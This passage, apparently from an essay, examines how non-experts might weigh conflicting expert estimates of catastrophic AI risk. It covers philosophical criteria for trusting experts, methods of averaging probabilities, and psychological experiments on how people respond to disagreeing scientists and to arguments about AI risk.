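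A novice can also break the question into parts that different experts know best. Engineers know most about how present systems fail, economists about how quickly firms adopt new technology, and forecasters about how often dramatic predictions come true. An estimate of catastrophic risk draws on all three kinds of knowledge, and no established profession specializes in combining them.

The experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. When only one expert has a reason to mislead, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other.

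Both sides of the AI dispute have something at stake. Company employees gain if the public thinks their products are safe, and safety researchers' grants depend on the belief that AI is dangerous. Goldman also points out that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders find hard to detect. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, and suspects that this is our usual situation. Testimony against the speaker's interest should count for more, so the high risk estimates from Hubinger and Nanda, who work for AI companies, deserve some extra weight. But a suspicious listener could see even those estimates as advertising for a powerful product.

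The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that citizens can reliably judge what trustworthy scientists agree on, and uses global warming as her test case. She thinks an ordinary education and access to the internet are enough to apply four criteria:

- **Expertise:** Scientists active in the relevant field rank above scientists from other fields, and those whose work the field relies on rank higher still.
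- **Honesty:** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility:** A responsible expert answers objections, shares data and submits work to peer review before taking it to the press.
- **Consensus:** The citizen looks for a conclusion that the great majority of trustworthy experts share.

Anderson illustrates the third criterion with a dispute about evolution. A denier says that no fossils link one species to another, a palaeontologist replies with a list of the whale's fossil ancestors, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows no biology can tell that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

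Anderson's criteria work well on global warming because the experts who pass the first three mostly agree. The criteria would also help a novice dismiss cranks on either side of the AI debate, but LeCun, Hinton and many others who disagree with each other would remain. The preference for peer review would count against sceptics who argue mainly in the media, and against safety research that companies publish themselves. Where there is no consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

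Even finding out whether experts agree takes some skill. A reader of the 2024 AI Impacts survey, for instance, has to notice the low response rate and work out how it might skew the results. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop looking for a solution to the problem of how novices can decide which experts to trust, because novices' efforts to do so won't reliably lead them to better justified judgements. This seems too pessimistic about novices' ability to rule out bad sources, but fairly accurate about their ability to choose among good ones.

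### When numbers count

Goldman uses Bayesian updating to work out when a second expert's agreement should add anything. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their combined testimony is:

[P(X believes it, if true) ÷ P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y believes it, if true and X believes it) ÷ P(Y believes it, if false and X believes it)]

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. A follower who adopts 80% of X's opinions, whether true or false, also adds nothing, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

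Suppose ten experts all say that an AI catastrophe is coming, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true than if it were false. A novice starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the experts reached their conclusions independently, she should double her odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, which takes her to about 91%. Now suppose the first expert devised an argument, and the other nine read it and would have accepted it whether or not its conclusion was true. She should then double her odds only once, which takes her to 2%. If each of the nine checked the argument a little, and was 5% more likely to endorse it if the conclusion was true, their endorsements together would multiply her odds by only about another 1.55, taking her to 3%.

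Experts can be partly independent even when one starts from another's argument. Goldman allows that the second expert may look for flaws the first missed and accept the argument only after finding none. Unfortunately, a novice can seldom tell whether the second expert checked the argument carefully or simply agreed with it.

The researchers who answer AI Impacts surveys go to the same conferences and follow the same news, so their thousands of answers amount to far fewer separate pieces of evidence. The same is true of sceptics who all start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger one. Agreement between rival camps is especially useful because neither side is likely to have copied the other. In 2023, for example, sceptics and the concerned agreed that AI will very probably outperform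 people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. A novice has better grounds for believing this forecast than either camp's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Combining 1% and 20%

A novice with no reason to prefer either expert may still want a single figure. The simplest method is to average the two probabilities:

(1% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 10.5%

The main alternative is to average the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. With two estimates, this amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so:

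√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050

Those are odds of about 1 to 20, or a probability of about 4.8%. The two methods give similar results when the estimates are moderate and differ more when one estimate is very low.

| Estimates | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 45% | 44.5% |
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% and 20% (final medians in the 2023 collaboration) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
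| One in a million and 20% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the simple average for a novice who thinks that one of two experts is right but has no idea which. If one says 1% and the other says 20%, she gives each figure a 50% chance of being right, which makes her own estimate 10.5%. The simple average also keeps related probabilities consistent. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third, while averaging the log-odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%.

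Averaging log-odds makes more sense if the experts have seen different amounts of the same evidence. A commenter under the essay simulated experts who follow the same growing body of evidence but stop at different times. Those who follow it longest tend to give the most extreme estimates, so a method that gives extreme estimates more influence performed better. He adds that on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website, averages of log-odds and medians have consistently beaten simple averages. This is real evidence for those methods, but it comes from questions that can be scored when they resolve, which nobody can do for extinction.

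Averaging log-odds can give extreme estimates too much influence. Suppose a novice combines LeCun's "effectively zero" with Yampolskiy's 99%. If she takes LeCun to mean one in a million, the result is about 1%, and if she takes him to mean one in a billion, it is about 0.03%. If he means exactly zero, the result is zero whatever anyone else believes. The simple average is close to 50% in every case, so it barely reflects how confident LeCun is. The simple average can also give one foolish high estimate too much influence. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, their simple average is about one in a hundred.

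The choice of method has already affected a published estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a prize competition essay, Bates used the log-odds method and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%. A critic replied that the headline figure should have been the average of the probabilities, 9.7%.

Neither average is right if the experts hold independent evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts each find separate evidence that lowers their own estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together the evidence divides them by nine, and the combined estimate is 10%, lower than either expert's own. AI experts share so much of their evidence that this correction is probably small, but its size depends on how much they share, which also affects how much weight to give the number of experts who hold each view.

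### Disagreement between equals

Averaging treats the experts as equals, and philosophers dispute how equals should respond when they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students who often get different answers to the same mathematics problem. In past disputes, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. When they next disagree, neither has an obvious reason to favour their own answer.

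Conciliatory views hold that when two equals disagree, each should become less confident. In the equal-weight version, each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Steadfast views allow each to keep trusting their own judgement. Participants in the 2023 collaboration behaved more like steadfast thinkers. If two people at the groups' starting medians, 0.10% and 25%, had given each other equal weight and averaged their probabilities, both would have moved to about 12.5%. Neither group moved nearly that far.

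The best-known objection to conciliatory views is that they undermine themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether conciliation is right, so anyone who practises it should lose confidence in it. *More hope for conciliationism* defends a precise version against this and other attacks, after one critic had written the view's "obituary". Steadfast views are accused of dogmatism. To justify keeping their own view, people tend to claim private evidence or decide that everyone on the other side is systematically misled. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* points out that people who do this no longer treat their opponents as equals.

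Either side in the AI dispute can always discount the other's judgment in this way. A sceptic can decide that people who trust long theoretical arguments are poor forecasters, and a concerned researcher can decide that the sceptics lack imagination. The students can check their past homework, but AI experts have no comparable track record on catastrophes.

Even a novice with no opinion of her own has reason to care whether the experts have already moved their estimates towards each other. If they have, each estimate contains some of the other expert's opinion, and averaging them counts that opinion twice. Experts who hold to their own views give her more separate information, so it would help her to know what each of them thought before they talked.

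### Acting without a single number

It is reasonable to suspend judgement on an unsettled question, but putting off a decision is still a choice about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues can't say whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but while she waits the patient isn't having surgery. A legislature that puts off a decision on AI likewise leaves the present rules in force.

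Sometimes the legislature can choose well without settling on a probability. If it judges a precaution by its expected benefit, the precaution is worthwhile when:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss from catastrophe > cost

In an invented case, legislators value avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a rule that makes companies report serious incidents costs $100 million and removes a thousandth of the risk. The rule is worth $1 billion at one expert's probability of 1% and $20 billion at the other's 20%. Its benefit exceeds its cost at any probability above 0.1%, so legislators can pass it without choosing between the two experts. The median estimate among sceptics in 2023, 0.12%, is just above that threshold, but LeCun's is below it.

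Suppose instead that the policy is a long halt to AI development, which costs $5 trillion and removes half of the risk. The halt is worth $0.5 trillion if the risk is 1% and $10 trillion if it is 20%, and it breaks even at 10%. The legislators now have to judge between the experts, or at least between ways of combining their estimates, because the halt is worth its cost at the simple average of 10.5% but not at the log-odds average of 4.8%. When a policy decision depends on how the estimates are combined, the combined figure is a weak basis for it.

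People can also dispute the other quantities in the calculation. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might value avoiding extinction ten times as much, which lowers the break-even point for the halt to 1%. Someone who expects a halt to put less careful developers ahead may think it would increase the risk, in which case it isn't worthwhile at any probability.

When a decision does depend on the estimate, it helps to know how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The remainder is ignorance. An expert who says 25% might be 25% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another who also says 25% might be 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Legislators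 who hear the first answer have little reason to wait before deciding on a costly measure. If they hear the second, paying for research first could be the better choice, provided the results would arrive before the danger. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise separates risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI doom.

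## What do people do when experts give them conflicting estimates?

A person who hears two experts disagree about a risk may have to decide which one to believe, and then settle on their own estimate. Psychologists have studied how people choose between experts, using disputes about topics such as dark matter and marijuana. Economists have studied how people settle on an estimate, using pollution as the topic. Their experiments weren't about AI, and the estimates in them were much closer together than published estimates of AI risk.

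### Choosing a side

Most people can't check a scientific argument, so they rely on cues, which are signs of who is likely to be right, such as credentials. In *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree*, Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann (2023) tested seven cues on 3,150 Americans. The disputes were real ones about the nature of dark matter, sea-level rise under climate change, and the benefits and risks of marijuana. The cues included which side had the majority, whether independent studies had replicated its evidence, and who employed the scientists. Each participant saw three of the seven cues, and the researchers pooled the answers to estimate the effect of each cue.

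The most influential cues were the majority position, replication, the quality of the information and the scientists' experience. Participants' prior attitudes, knowledge of science and interest in the topic made almost no difference to how they used the cues, but general mistrust of scientists moderately weakened the effect of the strongest ones. This makes sense, because someone who doubts that scientists are reliable learns less from hearing that most of them agree.

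The cues had the strongest effects in the dark matter dispute and the weakest in the marijuana dispute. Johnson (2019), in *Experiments in Lay Cues to the Relative Validity of Positions Taken*, found a similar pattern in two earlier experiments on the same topics, where cues tended to matter less to people who knew the topic or thought they did. AI risk could resemble either case. Few people have a settled view on instrumental convergence, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel qualified to judge how dangerous AI is.

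In the 2019 experiments, the weakest cues were the scientists' interests, their demographic similarity to the participant, and their values. If people mainly believed experts who seemed to share their values, the values cue should have been one of the strongest. Group loyalties have little bearing on dark matter, but sea level and marijuana are both political subjects in the United States. But a line of text about a scientist's values may affect people far less than hearing the same view from someone they know.

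What people say they find persuasive roughly matches the results of these experiments. *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists* (Johnson, 2022) reports an October 2015 survey in which 534 Americans rated 22 cues for judging disputing scientists. They gave the highest ratings to the quality of the research, the scientists' experience and whether their degrees were in a relevant field. They gave the lowest to interests, such as whether a scientist could start a business as a result of the position, and to demographic cues such as nationality. For eight of the cues, the rank correlation between the survey ratings and the effects in experiments was 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order.

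These ratings are less reliable than the correlation suggests. Each participant made 110 judgments, five for each cue, and about three quarters of them gave at least one cue the same score on all five scales. Johnson based his main results on the roughly two thirds of participants who did this for at most five cues. The sample was also better educated than the country overall, which may have raised the ratings of cues about research quality.

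One exception is the proportion of scientists on each side, which never made the top three in the survey but was one of the strongest cues in the experiments. People may be more influenced by how many scientists are on each side than they realise, or than they think they should be. This influence has limits. *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes* describes an experiment in which 2,600 Americans read a mock article that gave one of thirteen splits between two groups of scientists, from 100–0 to 0–100. The splits indirectly affected how much agreement readers saw among the scientists, but had less effect on their views of the topic itself.

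Journalists can weaken the majority cue further by quoting one expert from each side. According to The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows*, Derek Koehler found that people distinguish less sharply between high and low consensus when they read conflicting comments from individual experts, even if they also know how many experts are on each side. An article on AI risk that quotes only LeCun and Yampolskiy may therefore make readers think experts are evenly split between two extremes, although most surveyed researchers give answers far from both.

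The majority position on AI risk is also hard to identify. A journalist could accurately report either that most respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance or that nearly half gave it less, and the two reports would probably affect readers differently. Judging the estimates by replication is no easier, because nobody can repeat a forecast of extinction under controlled conditions. Researchers can replicate findings about today's systems, but the two sides disagree about what those findings imply.

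### Expertise counts for more than vested interest

A vested interest is a stake, financial or other, that a source has in being believed. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested how much a vested interest matters compared with expertise. Participants in three experiments each read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and a critic with an equally senior title called the findings debatable without giving an argument. The critic worked in the relevant field in some versions and a different field in others, so the same professor might be an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist. Some critics also had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Participants then rated how much they believed the original claim, from 0 to 10.

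| Participants | Belief when the critic worked in the field | Belief when the critic worked in another field | Effect of the critic's vested interest on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 psychology students in Australia | 5.54 | 6.19 | Rose from 5.67 to 6.06 |
| 110 people online, of 22 nationalities | 5.94 | 6.24 | None detected |
| 105 Australians online | 6.37 | 6.83 | None detected |

All three groups believed the claim less when the critic had relevant expertise. The effects were small, at 0.32, 0.14 and 0.24 standard deviations. Only the students believed the claim more when the critic had something to gain from disputing it, by 0.21 standard deviations.

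The third experiment also asked participants how much they trusted the critic. Their average rating fell from 4.95 to 3.96 when the critic had a vested interest, and from 5.52 to 3.39 when the critic worked in another field. Participants therefore trusted the critic less because of the vested interest, but this did not make them believe the original claim any more.

Part of the explanation may be that some participants missed the vested interest. When the researchers asked about it directly, participants identified it correctly in 12.0 of the 16 articles on average, compared with 13.9 for expertise. Some of the interests were subtle, such as holding a rival theory. The researchers also chose politically neutral claims. The effect might be larger in a news story that included how much money a critic stood to make.

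If people respond to AI news in the same way, a company scientist who dismisses catastrophic risk could lower readers' concern even if they think he is protecting his employer. A safety researcher whose grants depend on the danger being taken seriously could likewise raise their concern. In both cases, readers would give the speaker's interests less weight than Goldman recommends, but they may have a good reason. Johnson suggests that people rate interests as a poor cue because they expect both sides to have them, so knowing that one side has something to gain doesn't help them choose. That expectation fits the AI dispute, where both sides do have interests at stake.

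### Why people think experts disagree

People may also respond differently depending on why they think the experts disagree. Someone who blames incompetence has reason to look for a better expert, while someone who thinks the world is too complex to predict has reason to doubt every precise figure. Nathan Dieckmann led a survey of Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts in seven domains, including economics, health and terrorism. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) report in *Why do scientists disagree?* that people with less education or lower cognitive ability more often blamed the experts' incompetence. Those with more education or higher ability more often pointed to complexity and uncertainty, and also to bias, which may come from financial or ideological motives. People who said they knew a lot about a topic also tended to suspect bias.

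In their first study, Dieckmann and Johnson had 605 Americans rate 30 possible causes of scientific disputes. The answers fell into three groups: process and competence, interests and values, and complexity and uncertainty. People who blamed differences in research methods also tended to blame differences in skill, although good scientists often choose different methods. A similar confusion could arise over AI. If one forecaster starts from the slow pace of past change and another from how more capable species have displaced less capable ones, a reader could easily mistake this difference in method for incompetence on one side.

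It isn't clear who favours which explanation. In Dieckmann and Johnson's second study, attitudes and worldviews predicted people's explanations better than knowledge and skill. In the earlier survey, education and ability had mattered. They also cite a Finnish study of disputes about food additives, in which educated people favoured self-interest as an explanation and less educated people favoured the general difficulty of gaining scientific knowledge. This is nearly the reverse of the American pattern for incompetence and complexity. The studies used different questions and topics, so the difference may not be due to national culture.

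When people explain why experts disagree, some may also be expressing a general suspicion of scientists. In an earlier American study, people who mistrusted scientists rated every kind of cause as more likely, even complexity, which is nobody's fault. For AI risk, the 2023 adversarial collaboration and the study of podcast arguments suggest that complexity is the best-supported explanation, though neither could rule out some influence from interests.

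### Settling on a number

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) used choices to measure the risk that people infer from two conflicting estimates, because many people find small probabilities hard to state. They recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine moving to one of two areas. In the experiments on nerve disease, the areas differed only in the risk of getting the disease from pollution. Two studies gave different figures for Area A, such as 110 and 240 cases per million people, while the figure for Area B was exact. A computer program changed the risk in Area B until the participant found the two areas equally acceptable.

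The final figure for Area B reveals how much weight the participant gave each study:

weight on the higher estimate = (equivalent risk − lower estimate) ÷ (higher estimate − lower estimate)

Someone who gives 110 and 240 equal weight will treat Area A as equivalent to a known risk of 175. Participants who saw 110 first and 240 second gave an average of 191, which implies a 62% weight on the higher estimate, or (191 − 110) ÷ (240 − 110). Viscusi and colleagues then reversed the order, and in other versions told participants that one study was more recent than the other. The weights below are calculated from the averages they report.

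| Order of the estimates | Second study described as more recent? | Average equivalent risk (cases per million) | Weight on the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | No | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 197 | 67% |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 159 | 38% |

Viscusi and colleagues conclude that people tend to raise their estimates as the spread between studies grows. This is true when the higher figure comes last, but much of the effect is due to order. Averaged across both orders, the weight on the higher estimate in the wider pair is about 54% when participants had no dates and 53% when they did. A narrower pair, 150 and 200, produced weights of 56% to 57% in either order without dates. Overall, participants slightly favoured the higher estimate, but they favoured the last one much more.

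It can be sensible to favour the more recent study, since it may use better methods, but favouring the second of two undated studies is harder to defend. If readers did the same with AI risk, their estimates would depend partly on whether an article ends with the optimist or the pessimist.

Participants also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. The median stayed between 175 and 185 in all four versions, so the typical person gave the two studies roughly equal weight. But some participants adopted the more recent study's estimate exactly. When the higher estimate was more recent, 23 of 94 participants answered 240, and when the lower estimate was more recent, 18 of 74 answered 110. If something similar happens with AI, the average public estimate would match few people's views, because some would adopt one expert's figure while most would choose something in between.

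Another of their experiments, on terminal lymph cancer, suggests that people pay particular attention to the worst case. All participants saw an average estimate of 130 cases per million and a range 30 cases wide. When the range ran from 105 to 135, their average answer was 130.4. When it ran from 125 to 155, their answers were significantly higher.

In *Smoking status and public responses to ambiguous scientific risk evidence*, Viscusi used the two-area method to test whether the source of an estimate matters. The estimates were of the cancer risk from air pollution, and came from government scientists, scientists in the polluting industry, or one of each. Participants gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate, especially when the estimates conflicted. A reasonable person might discount a polluter's reassurances because it has a motive to play down the danger. But participants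 favored the higher estimate with both government and industry sources, so they weren't simply following the more credible source. Smokers were less likely to give the higher estimate disproportionate weight.

Viscusi calls the reaction alarmist. His argument that the method measures belief takes a few lines of algebra. Let S be the risk the participant believes exists in the uncertain area, R the known risk in the other area, U the value of staying healthy and V the value of having cancer. If the participant finds the areas equally attractive, then:

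(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV

This simplifies to (R − S)(U − V) = 0. Since staying healthy is better than having cancer, U and V differ, so R must equal S. The result doesn't depend on how much the participant fears cancer.

The method works only if participants care about the probability of cancer and not about how precisely scientists know it. Someone might believe that the risk is 175 per million but accept a known risk of 190 to avoid the uncertainty. The method would then record a belief of 190. So the extra weight on the higher estimate could be a mistaken belief about the risk, or a dislike of uncertainty combined with an accurate belief. This matters for policy because better information might correct a mistaken belief but wouldn't remove a dislike of uncertainty.

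### Vague estimates and contradictory ones

Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion, meaning a preference for a known probability over an unknown or imprecise one. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, people tended to choose an urn with a known chance of winning a prize over one with an unknown chance. Researchers have found similar behaviour with small probabilities of loss. But Viscusi, Magat and Huber note that the wider evidence is mixed, with some studies finding a preference for ambiguity.

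Ambiguity can even be an advantage if a person can learn by trying. A gambler may reasonably prefer a slot machine with unknown odds, because she can keep playing if it pays well and leave if it doesn't. A government that allows AI development while watching for danger is making a similar bet, but its argument depends on being able to stop development in time, whereas the gambler can always leave.

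People may also dislike disagreement itself. Conflict aversion is a preference for sources that agree on a vague range over sources that give precise but contradictory figures. For example, two experts might both say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, or one might say exactly 1% and the other exactly 20%. The lowest and highest figures are the same in both cases, but a conflict-averse listener prefers the experts who agree, perhaps because the contradiction suggests that at least one expert is wrong.

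The experiments on nerve disease can't separate these two reactions, because the uncertainty always came from two studies that disagreed. A participant who accepted a known risk of 191 to avoid an area with estimates of 110 and 240 might have disliked the imprecision or the contradiction. To find out which, researchers would need to show a comparison group a single range of 110 to 240 that both studies supported. Conflict aversion would give a panel of AI experts a reason to publish an agreed range instead of its members' individual estimates.

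Conflicting results can also make people feel that they have learned nothing. *How the public and scientists perceive advancement of knowledge from conflicting study results* reports that over half of participants didn't feel "we know more" after a second study failed to replicate the first. When the results strongly conflicted, some said that we know less than before. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because a new result can't destroy knowledge, but some participants may have meant that we know less than we thought, which can be true.

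This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conflict alarms people. Someone who feels the experts know nothing might adopt the highest estimate to be safe, or might ignore all of them. Viscusi's participants could not ignore the estimates because the experiment made them choose an area. A voter can lose interest in AI risk, so the two-area method may overstate how often conflict leads to alarm outside the laboratory.

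The number of estimates may also matter. In experiments by Harries, Yaniv and Harvey, people who saw several estimates gave less weight to those far from the rest. With only two estimates, as in the pollution studies, neither is an outlier. A reader who sees only LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates could be drawn towards the higher one, but might discount both if they appeared among twenty others.

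### From pollution to AI

The widest gap in the nerve disease experiments was between 110 and 240, a factor of about 2.2. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups' final medians for AI risk were 0.12% and 20%, which differ by a factor of more than 160. Gaps can be large for other hazards too. Viscusi mentions a British scientist who predicted that the human form of mad cow disease would kill between 500 and 500,000 people. The nerve disease experiments can't show how people respond to gaps this large.

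The difference matters because people might combine estimates on an ordinary scale, where the midpoint of 110 and 240 is 175, or on a ratio scale, where it is about 162. The participants' answers were usually closer to 175, but the two midpoints are close enough that a small change in weight could account for the difference. With AI estimates, the choice of scale can matter far more than the weight. The calculation below applies two of the weights from the nerve disease experiments to the 2023 medians, using log-odds for the ratio scale.

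| Weight on the higher estimate | Result from combining probabilities | Result from combining log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| 62% | 12.5% | 3.2% |

Favouring the higher estimate changes a reader's final estimate by about three percentage points on the ordinary scale and two on the log-odds scale. Switching between the scales changes it by eight or nine points. So even if Viscusi's weights applied exactly to AI, we couldn't tell from them whether a typical reader ends up near 2% or near 10%.

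The way a question expresses probability may influence which scale people use. In the side experiment to the 2022 tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages made a large difference. Someone who reads "0.12%" and "20%" may treat the first as practically zero and halve the second. The same person might choose a figure between "1 in 830" and "1 in 5" differently. A direct test would show people the same pair of AI estimates in both formats, vary which estimate came last, and let some people decline to give a number.

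AI risk differs from the pollution risks in kind as well as in size. Participants in the pollution studies could reasonably assume that scientists had counted cases of disease, so two studies with different results were two measurements of the same thing. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks*, point out that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples, which is a particular problem for novel risks. There is no sample at all for human extinction, and conflicting estimates of AI risk come from different theories of what AI will do. People who understand this have less reason to average the estimates and more reason to ask which theory is better.

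The imaginary move was also private and involved no politics. Participants had no earlier opinion of Area A, and nobody they knew would think less of them for choosing it. Viscusi designed the task this way so that their answers would depend only on the information he gave them. Many people who hear an estimate of AI risk already have an opinion about AI and the companies that build it, and that opinion can outweigh both experts' estimates.

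## Do beliefs about catastrophic AI risk move with arguments and events?

If beliefs about AI risk follow evidence, they should change when people encounter arguments or news that give them evidence that is new to them. Researchers have tested this for arguments by asking the same people to estimate the risk before and after hearing one. The evidence about events is weaker because it comes mostly from polls that survey different people at different times.

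### Short arguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy poll" in which AI Impacts tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their probability again. Ten texts were real arguments, and the eleventh was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The researchers introduced the control, too, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

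In the first version, a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the overall shift was upward. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

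AI Impacts reports that the real arguments raised estimates by an average of "about 1.3%". This almost certainly means percentage points, since a relative rise of 1.3% on the average estimate of 24% would be only 0.3 points. The effect is tiny either way, and it may be due to chance. In a group of 500, about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time. The drop among the 40 people who saw counterarguments is harder to attribute to chance, since a split that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time.

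The counterarguments may have been better than the arguments, but they also came last, and participants in the pollution experiments gave extra weight to whichever estimate they saw last. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggests following each counterargument with a reply. If beliefs then changed direction again, the order would matter more than the content.

The control text makes the results even harder to interpret. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's probability estimates, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. One participant rated an argument for AI risk 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some estimates probably changed only because people had difficulty giving the same answer twice. Changes were more common when people answered with a slider, which is hard to set to the same number again, than when they typed a figure or clicked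 a button.

Answer format also affected people's first estimates. Those who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower estimates than the others, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. The median first estimate across all formats was 11%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had earlier found a median of about 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Because first estimates are this unsettled, a shift of one percentage point is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs.

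The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people who worry about extinction often use it in public. Participants may have ignored the experts, or they may have deferred to them. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, and the median participant started at 11%, so deferring would have meant lowering that estimate. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some participants that experts say 5% and others that experts say 30%. If participants defer to experts, the second group should end up with higher estimates.

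The most effective texts described ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because AI speeds up change or gives people tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower. But only about 45 people read each text in the main round, so the order could easily differ in another sample.

### An hour with one speaker

A live talk gives people more time with an argument than a survey paragraph does. The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied began with a 13-minute talk in which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked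 questions for 13 minutes.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it can only move by whole ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

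| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship with their estimates, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. This is roughly what we would expect if people were responding to evidence, since someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again.

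But newcomers might also have moved towards any confident speaker, including one who argued that the risk was negligible. Confidence rose most among people who said they had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot after an hour of hearing mainly one side. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to say they had known little. The experts were self-described, and the fall in their average comes from two people.

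Kestin and Soares had no control group of people who answered twice without attending. Random drift is unlikely to produce 29 rises and 6 falls, but other things could have raised the answers. Some people may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to skip the second. The audience had also chosen to come. Soares was the speaker, and Kestin, his co-author, ran the conversation. Independent researchers could repeat the survey with a sceptical speaker, and ask everyone again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

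By contrast, the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who had already heard a case for AI risk, barely changed their views in eight weeks. Together, the studies suggest that arguments about AI risk most affect people who are new to them and hear mainly one side. That gives whoever reaches the public first some influence, at least until the other side replies.

### Believing in a risk and ranking it first

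People can accept that AI might cause extinction and still care more about something else. At the Harvard event, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 96% agreed afterwards. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. People can agree with it without ranking AI above pandemics or nuclear war, or giving up anything to reduce the risk.

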